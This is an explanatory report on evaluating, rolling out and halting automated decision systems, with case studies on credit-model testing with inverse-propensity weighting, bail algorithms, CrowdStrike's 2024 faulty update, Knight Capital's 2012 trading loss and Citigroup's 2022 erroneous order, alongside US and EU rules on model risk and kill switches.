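A lender need not give every disputed applicant the same chance. It can approve more of those who narrowly missed the champion's cut-off, where a loan is less likely to go wrong, and fewer of those far below it. A plain average of the outcomes would then be too optimistic, because the safer applicants are over-represented. Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for this by dividing each outcome by the applicant's chance of approval:

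estimated default rate = (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ / pᵢ)

N is the number of applicants in the group, and the sum runs over those who received a loan. yᵢ is 1 if applicant i defaulted and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the approval probability the lender assigned to that applicant. Someone approved with a probability of one in eight represents eight similar applicants.

Suppose 160 of the 200 disputed applicants are near the cut-off and the lender approves one in eight, which makes 20 loans, of which 2 default. The other 40 are far below it. The lender approves one in 20 of them, which makes 2 loans, of which 1 defaults. The plain default rate is 3 out of 22, or 14 per cent. The weighted estimate is

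(2 × 8 + 1 × 20) / 200 = 36 / 200 = 18 per cent.

The same formula covers everyone the challenger would approve. The 520 applicants both models approved were certain to get a loan, so each has a weight of 1. The estimated default rate for the challenger's 720 loans is therefore (26 + 36) / 720, or 8.6 per cent.

The method's weakness is that a single borrower can change the result. In the example, one borrower contributes 20 of the 36 estimated defaults. Had that person repaid, the estimated default rate for the disputed group would have been 8 per cent instead of 18, and the group would have looked profitable instead of clearly unprofitable. Analysts often cap the largest weights to make the estimate steadier, but a capped estimate is no longer right on average.

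The weights are valid only if every applicant in the group had some chance of approval and the lender knows that chance. This is easy to know if a random-number generator made the choice and the lender logged the probability at the time. If people made the choice, analysts must estimate the chance from past records, and the estimate is sound only if the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and repayment. If the champion applies a strict cut-off, the chance of approval below it is zero, so the weight would be 1/0 and no calculation on past data can recover the missing rate.

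The method also suits fraud checks, where a company likewise never learns whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent. Michael Manapat of the payments company Stripe described this design in a 2015 talk, *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*. Stripe lets through a random share of the payments its model would block, with a lower chance for more suspicious ones, and weights the results to account for those different chances.

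### What studies of loans and bail have measured

*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues, 2019) uses data from a lender of small consumer loans that accepted 39,579 applicants in the usual way, declined 18,047, and lent to another 1,967 at random without scoring them. Of the borrowers accepted in the usual way, 39 per cent defaulted, compared with 66 per cent of those chosen at random. A model tested only on the borrowers accepted in the usual way would therefore have been tested on a much safer group than the people who apply.

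Selection by the old model can't explain that whole difference, however. Even if all 18,047 declined applicants had defaulted, the default rate among all applicants in the file would have been about 58 per cent. Either the file leaves out some refusals or the random loans went to a different mix of people, perhaps at a different time, so the comparison shows the direction of the bias but not its size.

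Courts deciding on bail face the same problem, since a defendant held in jail can't miss a court date. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied arrests in New York City from 2008 to 2013 and trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would fail to appear. Some of their evidence doesn't require estimating what jailed defendants would have done. Judges released 48.5 per cent of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56.3 per cent of those released failed to appear.

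The researchers compared the algorithm with the judges using a procedure called contraction, which doesn't require outcomes for defendants who were jailed. It relies on some judges being more lenient than others and on cases reaching them more or less by chance. The researchers started with the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, since their outcomes were known. The algorithm then picked the riskiest of these for jail until its release rate matched that of a stricter group of judges. Because both groups of judges saw similar defendants, the researchers could compare failures among the defendants the algorithm would still release with failures among those the stricter judges had released.

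Because of the same restriction, contraction can test an algorithm that jails more people than the most lenient judges do, but not one that releases people whom every judge would jail. A lender could use it to test a challenger's extra refusals, but not its extra approvals. Contraction also requires loan officers who differ in leniency and receive applications at random, which a lender using a single champion model with a fixed cut-off doesn't have.

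Kleinberg and colleagues' best-known estimates come from a simulation. It suggests that the algorithm could cut crime, which here mainly means failing to appear, by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime. Both estimates depend on an assumption about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, because the algorithm releases some of them. Contraction is stronger evidence that judges release many high-risk defendants than it is of the exact size of these gains.

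### What American supervisors expect

For 15 years, the main American text on such models was SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued this guidance on model risk in 2011. It recommended that a bank adjusting a model conduct a "parallel outcomes analysis", testing both the original and the adjusted version against actual outcomes. If the adjusted version did no better, the bank should expect to change it further before using it.

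The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued on 17 April with the OCC and the federal deposit insurer, replaces SR 11-7. It doesn't mention parallel runs. Its nearest equivalent is a suggestion that banks may benchmark a model against others. It says validation generally happens before first use, and suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely if a bank can't wait. It also describes a form of drift monitoring, in which banks compare a model's outputs with real outcomes and watch for changes in clients, products or markets that might degrade the model. It gives no advice on applicants who have no outcome because the bank declined them.

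This guidance is not binding. The agencies state that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism, though they may still act on unsafe practices or breaches of the law. An American bank that replaces its champion without a shadow run therefore breaks no rule in the guidance. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdraws a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models.

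The April guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The OCC addressed both in a framework for its examiners, issued on 4 November 2026, which uses the government's new term for AI, "super intelligence". The framework's examples place real-time credit decisions in the most critical of four risk tiers, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) notes that the framework mentions kill switches for agents that act incorrectly, and National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that it mentions procedures for suspending a system or reversing harmful actions. The framework creates no new requirements either. Conventional credit models stay under the April guidance, which mentions no stop control.

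### The European duties to stop and to monitor

The EU's binding AI Act classes most AI systems that assess an individual's creditworthiness as high-risk. Systems intended mainly to detect fraud are an exception, as Mondaq explains. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to enable the people overseeing it to override its output and halt it in a safe state, using a "stop" button or similar procedure. This is a kill switch rather than a circuit breaker, because the article sets no measured limit at which the system must halt. For a lender, the safe state would presumably be a queue of applications for human staff, who would lack the capacity to keep up.

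The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to monitor its operation. If the organisation has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. Banks satisfy the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. This exemption for banks refers only to monitoring, so they still appear to have the duty to suspend use.

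Users must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. Defaults often take longer than that to appear, so a lender that deleted its logs after six months could not compare many of its decisions with their results. Banks keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law requires, so the logs' usefulness for this comparison will depend on those rules.

Neither duty yet applies to credit scoring. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, amended the AI Act partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to National Law Review, it moved the start date for uses including credit assessment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to the text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the delay doesn't cover the chapter that requires suppliers to monitor their systems after sale. But it does cover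 the section that determines which systems are high-risk, so suppliers of credit models probably don't have to do much before December 2027.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for types of system that were lawfully on the market before the start date. Under the Act, it lasts until the design changes significantly. Even after that date, a lender could therefore avoid the new duties for years by keeping its old champion, but it would take them on if it switched to a better challenger.

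## CrowdStrike's 2024 update and release in stages

Some faults appear only when software runs on real machines, so even after testing, an organisation must decide how many machines get a new version at the same time. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its Windows customers all at once. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows devices. Many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Eric Geller of the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive puts the damage at billions of dollars.

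### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs on a customer's computer and monitors it for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can detect and block more than an ordinary program can. An error in that part can crash the whole computer.

The company's updates are either new versions of the program, which contain code, or small data files that list patterns of behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch between the program and the data files. Version 7.11 of the program, released in February 2024, could detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The definition for the matching data files had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

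For months this made no difference, because every file had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never looked up the missing value. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases also used a wildcard there. On 19 July a new file had a specific pattern in that field. The validator, CrowdStrike's checking software, passed the file because it was also written for 21 values. On customers' computers the program tried to read a 21st value, reached memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

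Running the update in shadow mode on those computers would not have been safe, because a shadow system is harmless only if its failure can't crash the machine it runs on. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and it crashed computers without having to block anything.

CrowdStrike already released program versions in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The data files skipped these stages because the company had designed them for a fast response to new threats. It relied on the validator, a stress test in March and the success of four earlier sets of patterns. The company stresses that the files are configuration data, not code, but this distinction is a poor guide to risk. Google attributes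 most of its incidents to releases of programs or configuration.

The file went out at 04:09 UTC and CrowdStrike withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later.

### How a staged rollout works

The developer first chooses a small group of machines that resembles the rest, ideally at random from each important type. Many companies update their own computers first, since their staff can repair them and no customer is harmed. The first stage can also limit what the new version may do, for example by letting an AI agent handle only small refunds. Old and new versions must be able to run safely side by side. Knight Capital's could not when it installed new trading software on only some of its servers in 2012.

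Engineers must then wait long enough for the machines to do the work that could expose a fault, and for the results to arrive. For video-encoding software, Google would wait at least until the new version has encoded one video. Google also advises against measurements that cover a longer period than the stage. In a 30-minute stage, for example, a count of errors over the past hour includes errors from before the release. The time of day also matters, because performance faults usually appear only under heavy load.

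The developer then compares the first group with the control group, which keeps the old version. A crashed computer can't report its crash, so the comparison must also count machines that have stopped reporting. Looking only at the overall total could miss them. If every machine in a first group of 1 per cent crashed, the total would fall by 1 per cent, and CrowdStrike says the number of its programs online normally varies by about that much from week to week.

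The team uses a rule written beforehand to decide whether to enlarge the release or reverse it. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, guidance for a release tool that Netflix and Google built, suggests starting with 95 as the passing score and 75 as the marginal one. The team could enlarge the release at 95 or above, reverse it below 75 and extend the wait in between. But an overall score can hide a serious failure. If the score were the percentage of 20 equally weighted measures that looked normal, a version that crashed computers but looked normal on the other 19 measures would score 95 and pass. Crashes therefore need their own limit. Google recommends judging the first, smallest stage by clear signs such as crashes and failed requests, and leaving subtler measures to larger stages. It also warns that noisy measures cause false alarms, after which staff may ignore the check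 or switch it off.

Automatic rollback is a circuit breaker that measures the difference between the two groups and restores the old version if it is too large. To re-arm it, the developer fixes the fault and starts again with the smallest group. If that group passes, the developer expands the release in stages, repeating the wait and the comparison at each one.

### What a first stage of 1 per cent would have saved

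The harm from a faulty release is roughly

machines that fail = N × s × f,

where N is the number of machines in the fleet, s is the share that receives the release and f is the share of those that fail. Microsoft's 8.5 million counts affected machines, so it is already the product of all three. The comparison with a staged release therefore doesn't require the size of CrowdStrike's fleet or the failure rate. If the company had released the file to a random 1 per cent of the same machines and stopped there, the number of failures would have been about

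0.01 × 8,500,000 = 85,000.

If the failures were spread evenly over the 78 minutes, CrowdStrike would have had to withdraw the file within about 47 seconds to achieve the same result by speed alone.

Even 85,000 crashed computers would be a serious incident, and the first group can be much smaller than 1 per cent of the fleet. CrowdStrike claimed in 2026 that its software ran on "hundreds of millions of devices", and 1 per cent of 200 million is 2 million. A fault that crashes every machine shows up in a group of 100, but a developer needs about 3,000 machines to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing, at least once, a fault that hits one in 1,000. A company with a very large fleet could therefore start with a few thousand machines and treat 1 per cent as the second stage.

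The saving also depends on how often the first stage catches the fault. Suppose it catches nine in ten faults of this size, and the tenth reaches everyone. The average number of failures is then

0.9 × 85,000 + 0.1 × 8,500,000 = 926,500,

which is about a ninth of the harm from an unstaged release instead of a hundredth. Nearly all of that remaining harm comes from the faults that the first stage misses. Published evidence on how many it catches is thin. Davidovich and Chamley, in *Canary analysis*, report an estimate by the navigation app Waze that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that users notice. Davidovich works at Waze, and some of the other incidents may have had nothing to do with a release.

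### Faults that a first stage misses

A fault can appear after the waiting time has ended. Version 7.11 had gone through CrowdStrike's stages, and its mismatch caused no crash until 142 days after general release. Waiting a few more weeks would not have helped, because the trigger came in a later file. Staging that file probably would have helped. Computers crashed the next time Windows notified the program of the relevant kind of activity, so the first group would have failed quickly. A one-day stage can't reveal a fault that takes longer to appear, such as a program that uses slightly more memory each day and exhausts it after ten. The developer can keep a small control group on the old version for several weeks and keep the old version ready for everyone else.

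The first group may also differ from the rest of the fleet. The July file crashed only Windows computers that had version 7.11 or later and were online during the 78 minutes. A first group of Macs, or of customers still on an older version, would have had no crashes. The file went out just after midnight in New York and in the early afternoon in Sydney, so a first group of American office computers might have passed because most were switched off. The rule for enlarging the release should therefore require a minimum number of machines in active use, as well as a minimum time.

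Relying on volunteers for the first group is a particular risk, because organisations that agree to go first may have newer equipment and more technical staff than those that decline. If a fault crashes only an old type of airport check-in terminal and no airport volunteers, the first group will have no failures, however large it is. The developer can prevent this by including some machines of every type, but only for the types it knows about.

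### Computers that could not receive the correction

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, which protected computers that had not yet received it but did much less for those that had already crashed. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* describes the crashed computers as stuck in reboot loops, and a computer that crashes each time it starts may never run long enough to download a correction. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*, staff had to apply the workaround by hand on each computer unless their organisation could automate it. If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million repairs would take about 2.1 million hours of work, and 85,000 would take about 21,000 hours.

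CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of its Windows programs online had returned to more than 97 per cent of the pre-update level by 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July. Those percentages include computers that never crashed, so they don't show what share of the 8.5 million that did were working again.

A staged rollout limits how many machines end up in this condition but doesn't restore any of them. To recover, a machine must already have a fallback state stored on it. The security program could keep its previous data file and return to it after, say, two failed starts in a row. This breaker would work without a network connection, provided it runs before the faulty file loads.

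### The cost of delay

While a security update is in its first stage, the other machines lack its protection. *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, notes that Falcon still works if a customer pauses its updates but becomes less effective over time. Clubic's *Microsoft Defender va pouvoir protéger les systèmes vulnérables* (2026) describes a similar risk with ordinary software fixes, where attackers exploit the days between a fix's release and its installation. There are also many more fixes to install. *Outlookのゼロデイ修正に注意* (2026), from the Japanese technology site @IT, lists 1,093 flaws fixed in Microsoft's November 2026 updates, including one that attackers were already exploiting. November was the third month in a row with roughly 1,000 flaws.

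This objection is stronger when the delay is longer or the attack is faster. Suppose a new attack breaks into one in a million unprotected computers per hour. If a company with 8.5 million computers holds an update back from 99 per cent of them for four hours, attackers break into about 34 computers that the update could have protected. If the update instead crashes every computer that receives it, releasing it to all of them at once crashes about 8.4 million more than a 1 per cent stage would. If a break-in is as bad as a crash, the delay is worthwhile when more than one update in 250,000 has such a fault. A break-in may be far worse, since the attacker can steal data or spread through the organisation. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold rises to about one in 2,500.

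These rates are invented, but the calculation supports a short first stage over none for files like CrowdStrike's. A faster attack would justify cutting the wait to an hour or less, which would still be long enough to reveal a fault that crashes computers almost at once. A CrowdStrike press release for a monitoring service cites "breakout times", the time an intruder needs to move beyond the first computer, as short as 27 seconds. Almost no new update could arrive in time to help the organisation under attack, so this speed is a stronger argument for having good detection already on the machine than for skipping the stages.

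A company can also protect machines while they wait for an update by temporarily restricting network connections or permissions around a known flaw. Clubic describes a Microsoft feature that does this, in public preview since November 2026. The feature simulates the effects of the restrictions on 90 days of recorded activity, and administrators approve the preventive measures. During an attack, however, it can impose restrictions on its own, and a wrong one could stop legitimate work.

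### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike first added two checks, both in place by 27 July 2024, to reduce the chance that a similar mistake would crash a computer. One checks the length of the list before the program reads from it, and the other compares the number of fields and values when engineers build the program. CrowdStrike now tests every field with a specific pattern as well as a wildcard. It also began releasing the data files in stages, waiting after each stage and rolling back the update if problems appear.

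Customers can now decide where and when the data files arrive. This lets a hospital avoid being among the first to receive an update, but it can make the early groups less representative. If most hospitals wait, a fault that affects only hospital equipment will not appear until late in the rollout.

Microsoft announced its own programme in *Windows security and resiliency* (2024). Antivirus suppliers must now release updates gradually and monitor the effects, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). In the same announcement, CrowdStrike states that it meets all the new standards. The announcement sets no minimum size for the first group to receive an update and no minimum waiting time. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) says that since April 2025 suppliers have had to meet the programme's requirements to keep the right to sign antivirus drivers, which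 run in the kernel.

In August 2025, Microsoft released Quick Machine Recovery, which lets it repair computers that can't start by sending a fix through the small recovery system that loads when Windows fails. Microsoft planned to turn it on by default for home editions but let administrators decide for business editions, so organisations like those hit in 2024 have to enable it before a failure.

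Microsoft's *What's next* announced on 17 November 2026 that a new platform in Windows 11 lets security products do more of their work outside the kernel. CrowdStrike is one of the companies that helped develop it, according to OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* (2026). If a product running outside the kernel crashes, Windows should keep running, though the computer may be unprotected. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* points out that suppliers will not all abandon their kernel drivers at once, and that a product outside the kernel can still freeze, slow the computer or apply a wrong rule. These products still need a staged rollout, because a wrong rule that blocks a hospital's records program would block it on every computer that receives the rule.

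## Knight Capital's 2012 trading loss and the missing automatic stop

Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, installed new software in stages in the summer of 2012 but switched it on everywhere at once. For about 45 minutes on 1 August, its software traded shares that nobody had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, issued to settle its case against Knight. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

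### Old code on the eighth server

Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders. If a customer wanted 500 shares, SMARS might send five child orders of 100 shares to different exchanges. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the count reached the full amount.

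Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counting function earlier in the router's sequence of steps. Power Peg could then no longer stop when an order was complete, but nobody retested it.

In 2012 Knight wrote new code to take part in a programme for small investors' orders that the New York Stock Exchange was about to open. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight intended to delete Power Peg during the installation, so that "yes" would activate the new code instead. From 27 July it installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

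These stages gave little protection because the exchange's programme did not start until 1 August. Before then, the updated servers presumably received no orders that used the new code. All eight servers began handling such orders on the same morning.

Staff could also have noticed the problem from emails they received before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, some customers' orders for pre-market trading caused an internal system to send 97 of these emails, which cited an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

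### Four million trades from 212 orders

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded their completion but did not send this information to the router. From 212 parent orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

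Trading on this scale moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price changed by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Shares in Wizzard Software rose above $14 after closing at $3.50 the night before, according to *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (2012). Some other traders paid more than they otherwise would have, and others received more.

*Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012) reported that much of the loss seemed to come from reselling overpriced shares at lower prices. The first estimate, $440 million, exceeded the firm's revenue for the previous quarter. Knight raised $400 million from investors within a week of the loss to survive, and later put the loss at $461.1 million, including related costs. In October 2013, the SEC announced a $12 million penalty and required Knight to hire an independent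 consultant to review its controls (SEC, 2013).

### A rollback that spread the fault

Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg was still on those servers, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg began to run there too. If the router shared orders evenly among the servers, the proportion reaching Power Peg rose from one-eighth to 100%.

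Restoring the previous version is usually a sensible response to trouble after a release. It failed here because orders kept arriving with the flag set to "yes", and the old software was harmless only without such orders. A safe rollback would have started by blocking those orders or disconnecting the router. Before the release, Knight could have tested the old version on the new orders and learned that it had no safe version to return to. Giving the new feature its own flag would have avoided the conflict.

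Disconnecting the router would have been a tolerable fallback for customers, since large brokers could send their orders elsewhere. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced (2012) report in *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* that TD Ameritrade's chief executive described Knight as one of many destinations for its orders, and that the exchange contacted Knight within minutes of the opening. Knight therefore had early notice of the problem, but it had no procedure for when its technicians should disconnect a faulty system from the market.

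### Limits without a connection to the router

Knight had limits, including one that kept an order's price within 9.5 per cent of the best market price at the time the router received the parent order. This limit did not apply to orders for the exchange's opening auction that arrived before the market opened, and the 212 parent orders were such orders. Even if it had applied, it would have allowed any number of trades as long as the market price moved by less than 9.5 per cent.

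Knight also had a $2 million limit on its 33 Account, which held shares from trades that its systems could not match to the unfilled part of a customer's order. Shares from Power Peg's surplus trades collected there. But Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders, so exceeding it had no effect on trading.

A position limit connected to an automatic stop could probably have acted within seconds. The unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion after 45 minutes, which is an average growth of about $2.5 million per second. At that rate, the account would have passed $2 million in less than a second. A limit that low might have caused false trips because the account also held positions from other sources, but a $20 million limit would have tripped in about eight seconds.

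Knight relied on staff to watch PMON, a program that displayed positions after trades had taken place. Senior staff saw a large position building up in the 33 Account when the market opened. PMON sent no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so staff had to know them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so a circuit breaker using its figures would have tripped late. The 33 Account held a mixture of positions, which made it even harder to find the source of the trades.

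Knight already had software that automatically stopped trading for certain strategies in one of its trading groups when profits or losses passed a limit, but the router had no similar protection.

### What an earlier stop might have saved

A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages about $10.2 million a minute. The table applies this rate to a stop that also cancels all outstanding orders.

| Time of stop | Unwanted positions | Loss | Saving |
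|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million | $450 million |
| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million | $409 million |
| 10 minutes | $1,478 million | $102 million | $358 million |
| 45 minutes | $6,650 million | $460 million | None |

The assumption of a constant rate is probably wrong. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues compared trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange that morning with the average of the previous seven days. Volume was 12 per cent higher in the first minute and 116 per cent higher by the third, and the difference peaked at 9:58. These figures include everyone's trades, so they don't show Knight's exact rate, but they suggest the fault started slowly. If the rate of loss had risen steadily from zero, the loss after ten minutes would have been about $23 million, not $102 million.

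A stop would also have left Knight with the shares it had already bought and the short sales it still had to cover. Unwinding these positions costs money, because a large sale pushes the price down and a large purchase pushes it up. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy Knight's accumulated shares, but at a discount. The $460 million includes the cost of unwinding, which the table spreads evenly over the 45 minutes. A smaller position usually costs less to unwind per dollar of shares. After one minute at the constant rate, Knight would have held about $1 million in each stock on average, compared with $43 million at the end.

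Both corrections suggest that an early stop would have saved more than the table shows. The case for a kill switch is therefore stronger than the speed of the trading might suggest. The exchange's warning came within minutes, so a person with the authority and means to disconnect the router could probably have prevented more than three-quarters of the loss by doing so after ten minutes, and an automatic stop could have prevented nearly all of it.

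### What the market access rule requires

The SEC already required automatic controls of this kind. It adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (SEC, 2010) requires brokers to use software that applies two financial controls before an order reaches the market. The first blocks orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset total limit on credit or capital. The second blocks erroneous orders by checking price and size, for each order or over a short period, and by looking for duplicates.

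The rule sets no dollar limits. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), brokers choose their own thresholds but should be able to explain how each one meaningfully limits exposure. They must review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

Checking each order individually would have missed Knight's fault, because routers are built to send small orders at market prices. The trades averaged about 100 shares, worth roughly $1,700 if few of them cancelled each other out. A rule that blocked any order above $50,000 would have let them through at almost 1,500 a second. A check for duplicates might have done better, but routers often legitimately send several identical child orders, and brokers told the SEC that such checks could reject genuine orders.

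A cumulative limit compares each new order with what has gone before. For a parent order of Q shares, the router may send a child order of q shares only if

E + O + q ≤ Q,

where E is the number of shares already traded and O the number in child orders still waiting. With a customer's order for 500 shares, five child orders of 100 use up the allowance and the sixth fails. This is one way to carry out the comparison that the SEC found missing at Knight, between the orders entering the router and those leaving it. It needs no estimate of how much trading is normal. But the check must run separately from the router, because Knight had disabled Power Peg's own count by moving a piece of code.

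The comparison can't catch an error in the parent order itself, such as an extra zero. A limit on the whole firm's exposure can, but it must be high enough to allow ordinary business. Knight lost about 7 cents per dollar of unwanted positions. At that rate, a limit of $100 million would have allowed a loss of about $7 million, and a limit of $1 billion about $69 million. The firm must also add purchases and sales together when it measures exposure, because subtracting one from the other would have made Knight's $6.65 billion of positions look like $350 million.

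Some brokers wanted to count only completed trades towards the limit. The SEC refused, because a fast system can have a lot of money at risk in orders that have not yet traded. It did let brokers discount those orders if only a small share normally results in trades. The discount is reasonable for ordinary business but risky in a malfunction. If a broker expects 5 per cent of its orders to trade and counts them at that rate, a fault that makes all of them trade will create 20 times the exposure the broker has recorded.

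Knight had been subject to the rule for a year, and its compliance department had concluded that the firm met it. The staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks left test data in use after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that desk's system so that it would stop quoting prices after a trade, but did not ask whether other systems needed a similar stop.

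*Market Access Rule*, by the brokerage industry's own regulator, FINRA, lists similar weaknesses that persist at some firms. These firms set unreasonable thresholds, rely on several separate controls without considering the total, or have no adequate procedure for changing a limit during the day. Raising a limit that has just blocked trading in effect re-arms a circuit breaker, so FINRA recommends that firms require approval and restore the original limit afterwards. An SEC proposal of June 2026 to repeal other trading rules would make only conforming changes to the market access rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026).

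Exchanges can also halt trading in a stock, but these halts respond to the stock's price rather than to one firm's exposure. The SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, said halts in individual stocks had helped limit the damage on 1 August (statement reproduced by the law firm CMS, 2012). The halts did not disconnect Knight, so its router could keep trading in every stock that remained open.

### Whether a shadow run would have found the fault

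A shadow run of the new code on a test machine could have passed, because the new code worked and the fault lay in the installation on one server. To find the fault, Knight would have had to test that server after installation, using orders with the flag set to "yes". Staff would have had to create those orders themselves, since the exchange's programme had not yet begun.

The test would also have needed simulated trades. A router in shadow mode sends nothing to an exchange, so it treats every order as incomplete, even if its software works correctly. Power Peg's fault was that it kept sending child orders after the parent order was complete. The test would have revealed this only if it had reported simulated trades back to the router and then checked whether the child orders stopped.

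Even a realistic test could have missed the faulty eighth server. If each test order went to one of the eight servers at random, the chance that n orders would all miss the faulty one is (7/8)ⁿ, which is 26 per cent for 10 orders and just under 5 per cent for 23. Deliberately sending one order to each server would have covered all of them with only eight orders.

A simpler precaution was to compare the software on the eight servers. The SEC concluded that a check by a second person could have prevented the incident, but that check would not have caught the error from 2005. If Knight had deliberately switched Power Peg back on, all eight servers could have run identical software with the same fault, and the firm would still have needed a cumulative limit to stop the orders.

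## Citigroup's 2022 trading error and warnings that can be overridden

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order to sell $444 billion. Knight Capital had no limit connected to the router that sent its orders, but Citigroup's firm had several. Some were hard blocks, which stop an order and don't let the trader override them. Others were soft blocks, which hold an order only until the trader chooses to continue. The trader overrode every soft block, and Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest.

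Two British regulators fined the firm. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of large firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe what happened to the order at each control.

### A number in the wrong box

A client had asked to sell futures on an index of global shares. The trade would leave Citigroup with about $1.075 billion of exposure to those shares, so the firm needed a hedge, a second position that gains when the first one loses. The trader planned to start by selling $58 million of European shares.

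Citigroup's order-entry system let traders enter the size of a basket of shares either in dollars or in units of an index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the entry created a $444 billion basket of 349 stocks.

The trader then checked a field that normally shows the basket's value. The data feed for the index price was unavailable, so the system multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of −1. The field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the true total, but the trader didn't check them. The system should have refused to continue without a price, because the default made the check appear to succeed.

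| Control | What happened | Orders left | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order entry | Trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks | Stopped 58 orders | 291 | $196 billion |
| Soft blocks | Trader overrode all of them | 291 | $196 billion |
| Final confirmation | Trader clicked "OK" | 291 | $196 billion |
| Entry to the trading system | System did not accept 7 orders | 284 | $189 billion |
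| Suspensions during trading | Four controls suspended 242 orders | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Cancellation at 09:10:30 | Trader cancelled what remained, after sales of $1.4 billion | None | None |

The hard blocks removed more than half of the basket's value, but they checked each stock's order separately. They stopped any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, and the 291 orders that passed averaged about $670 million. London had no hard block on the basket's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, and the FCA concluded that it would have stopped the whole basket. A hard block on orders above 95 per cent of a stock's average daily trading volume would also have stopped the basket, but the London firm applied that block only to orders that bypassed its trading algorithms.

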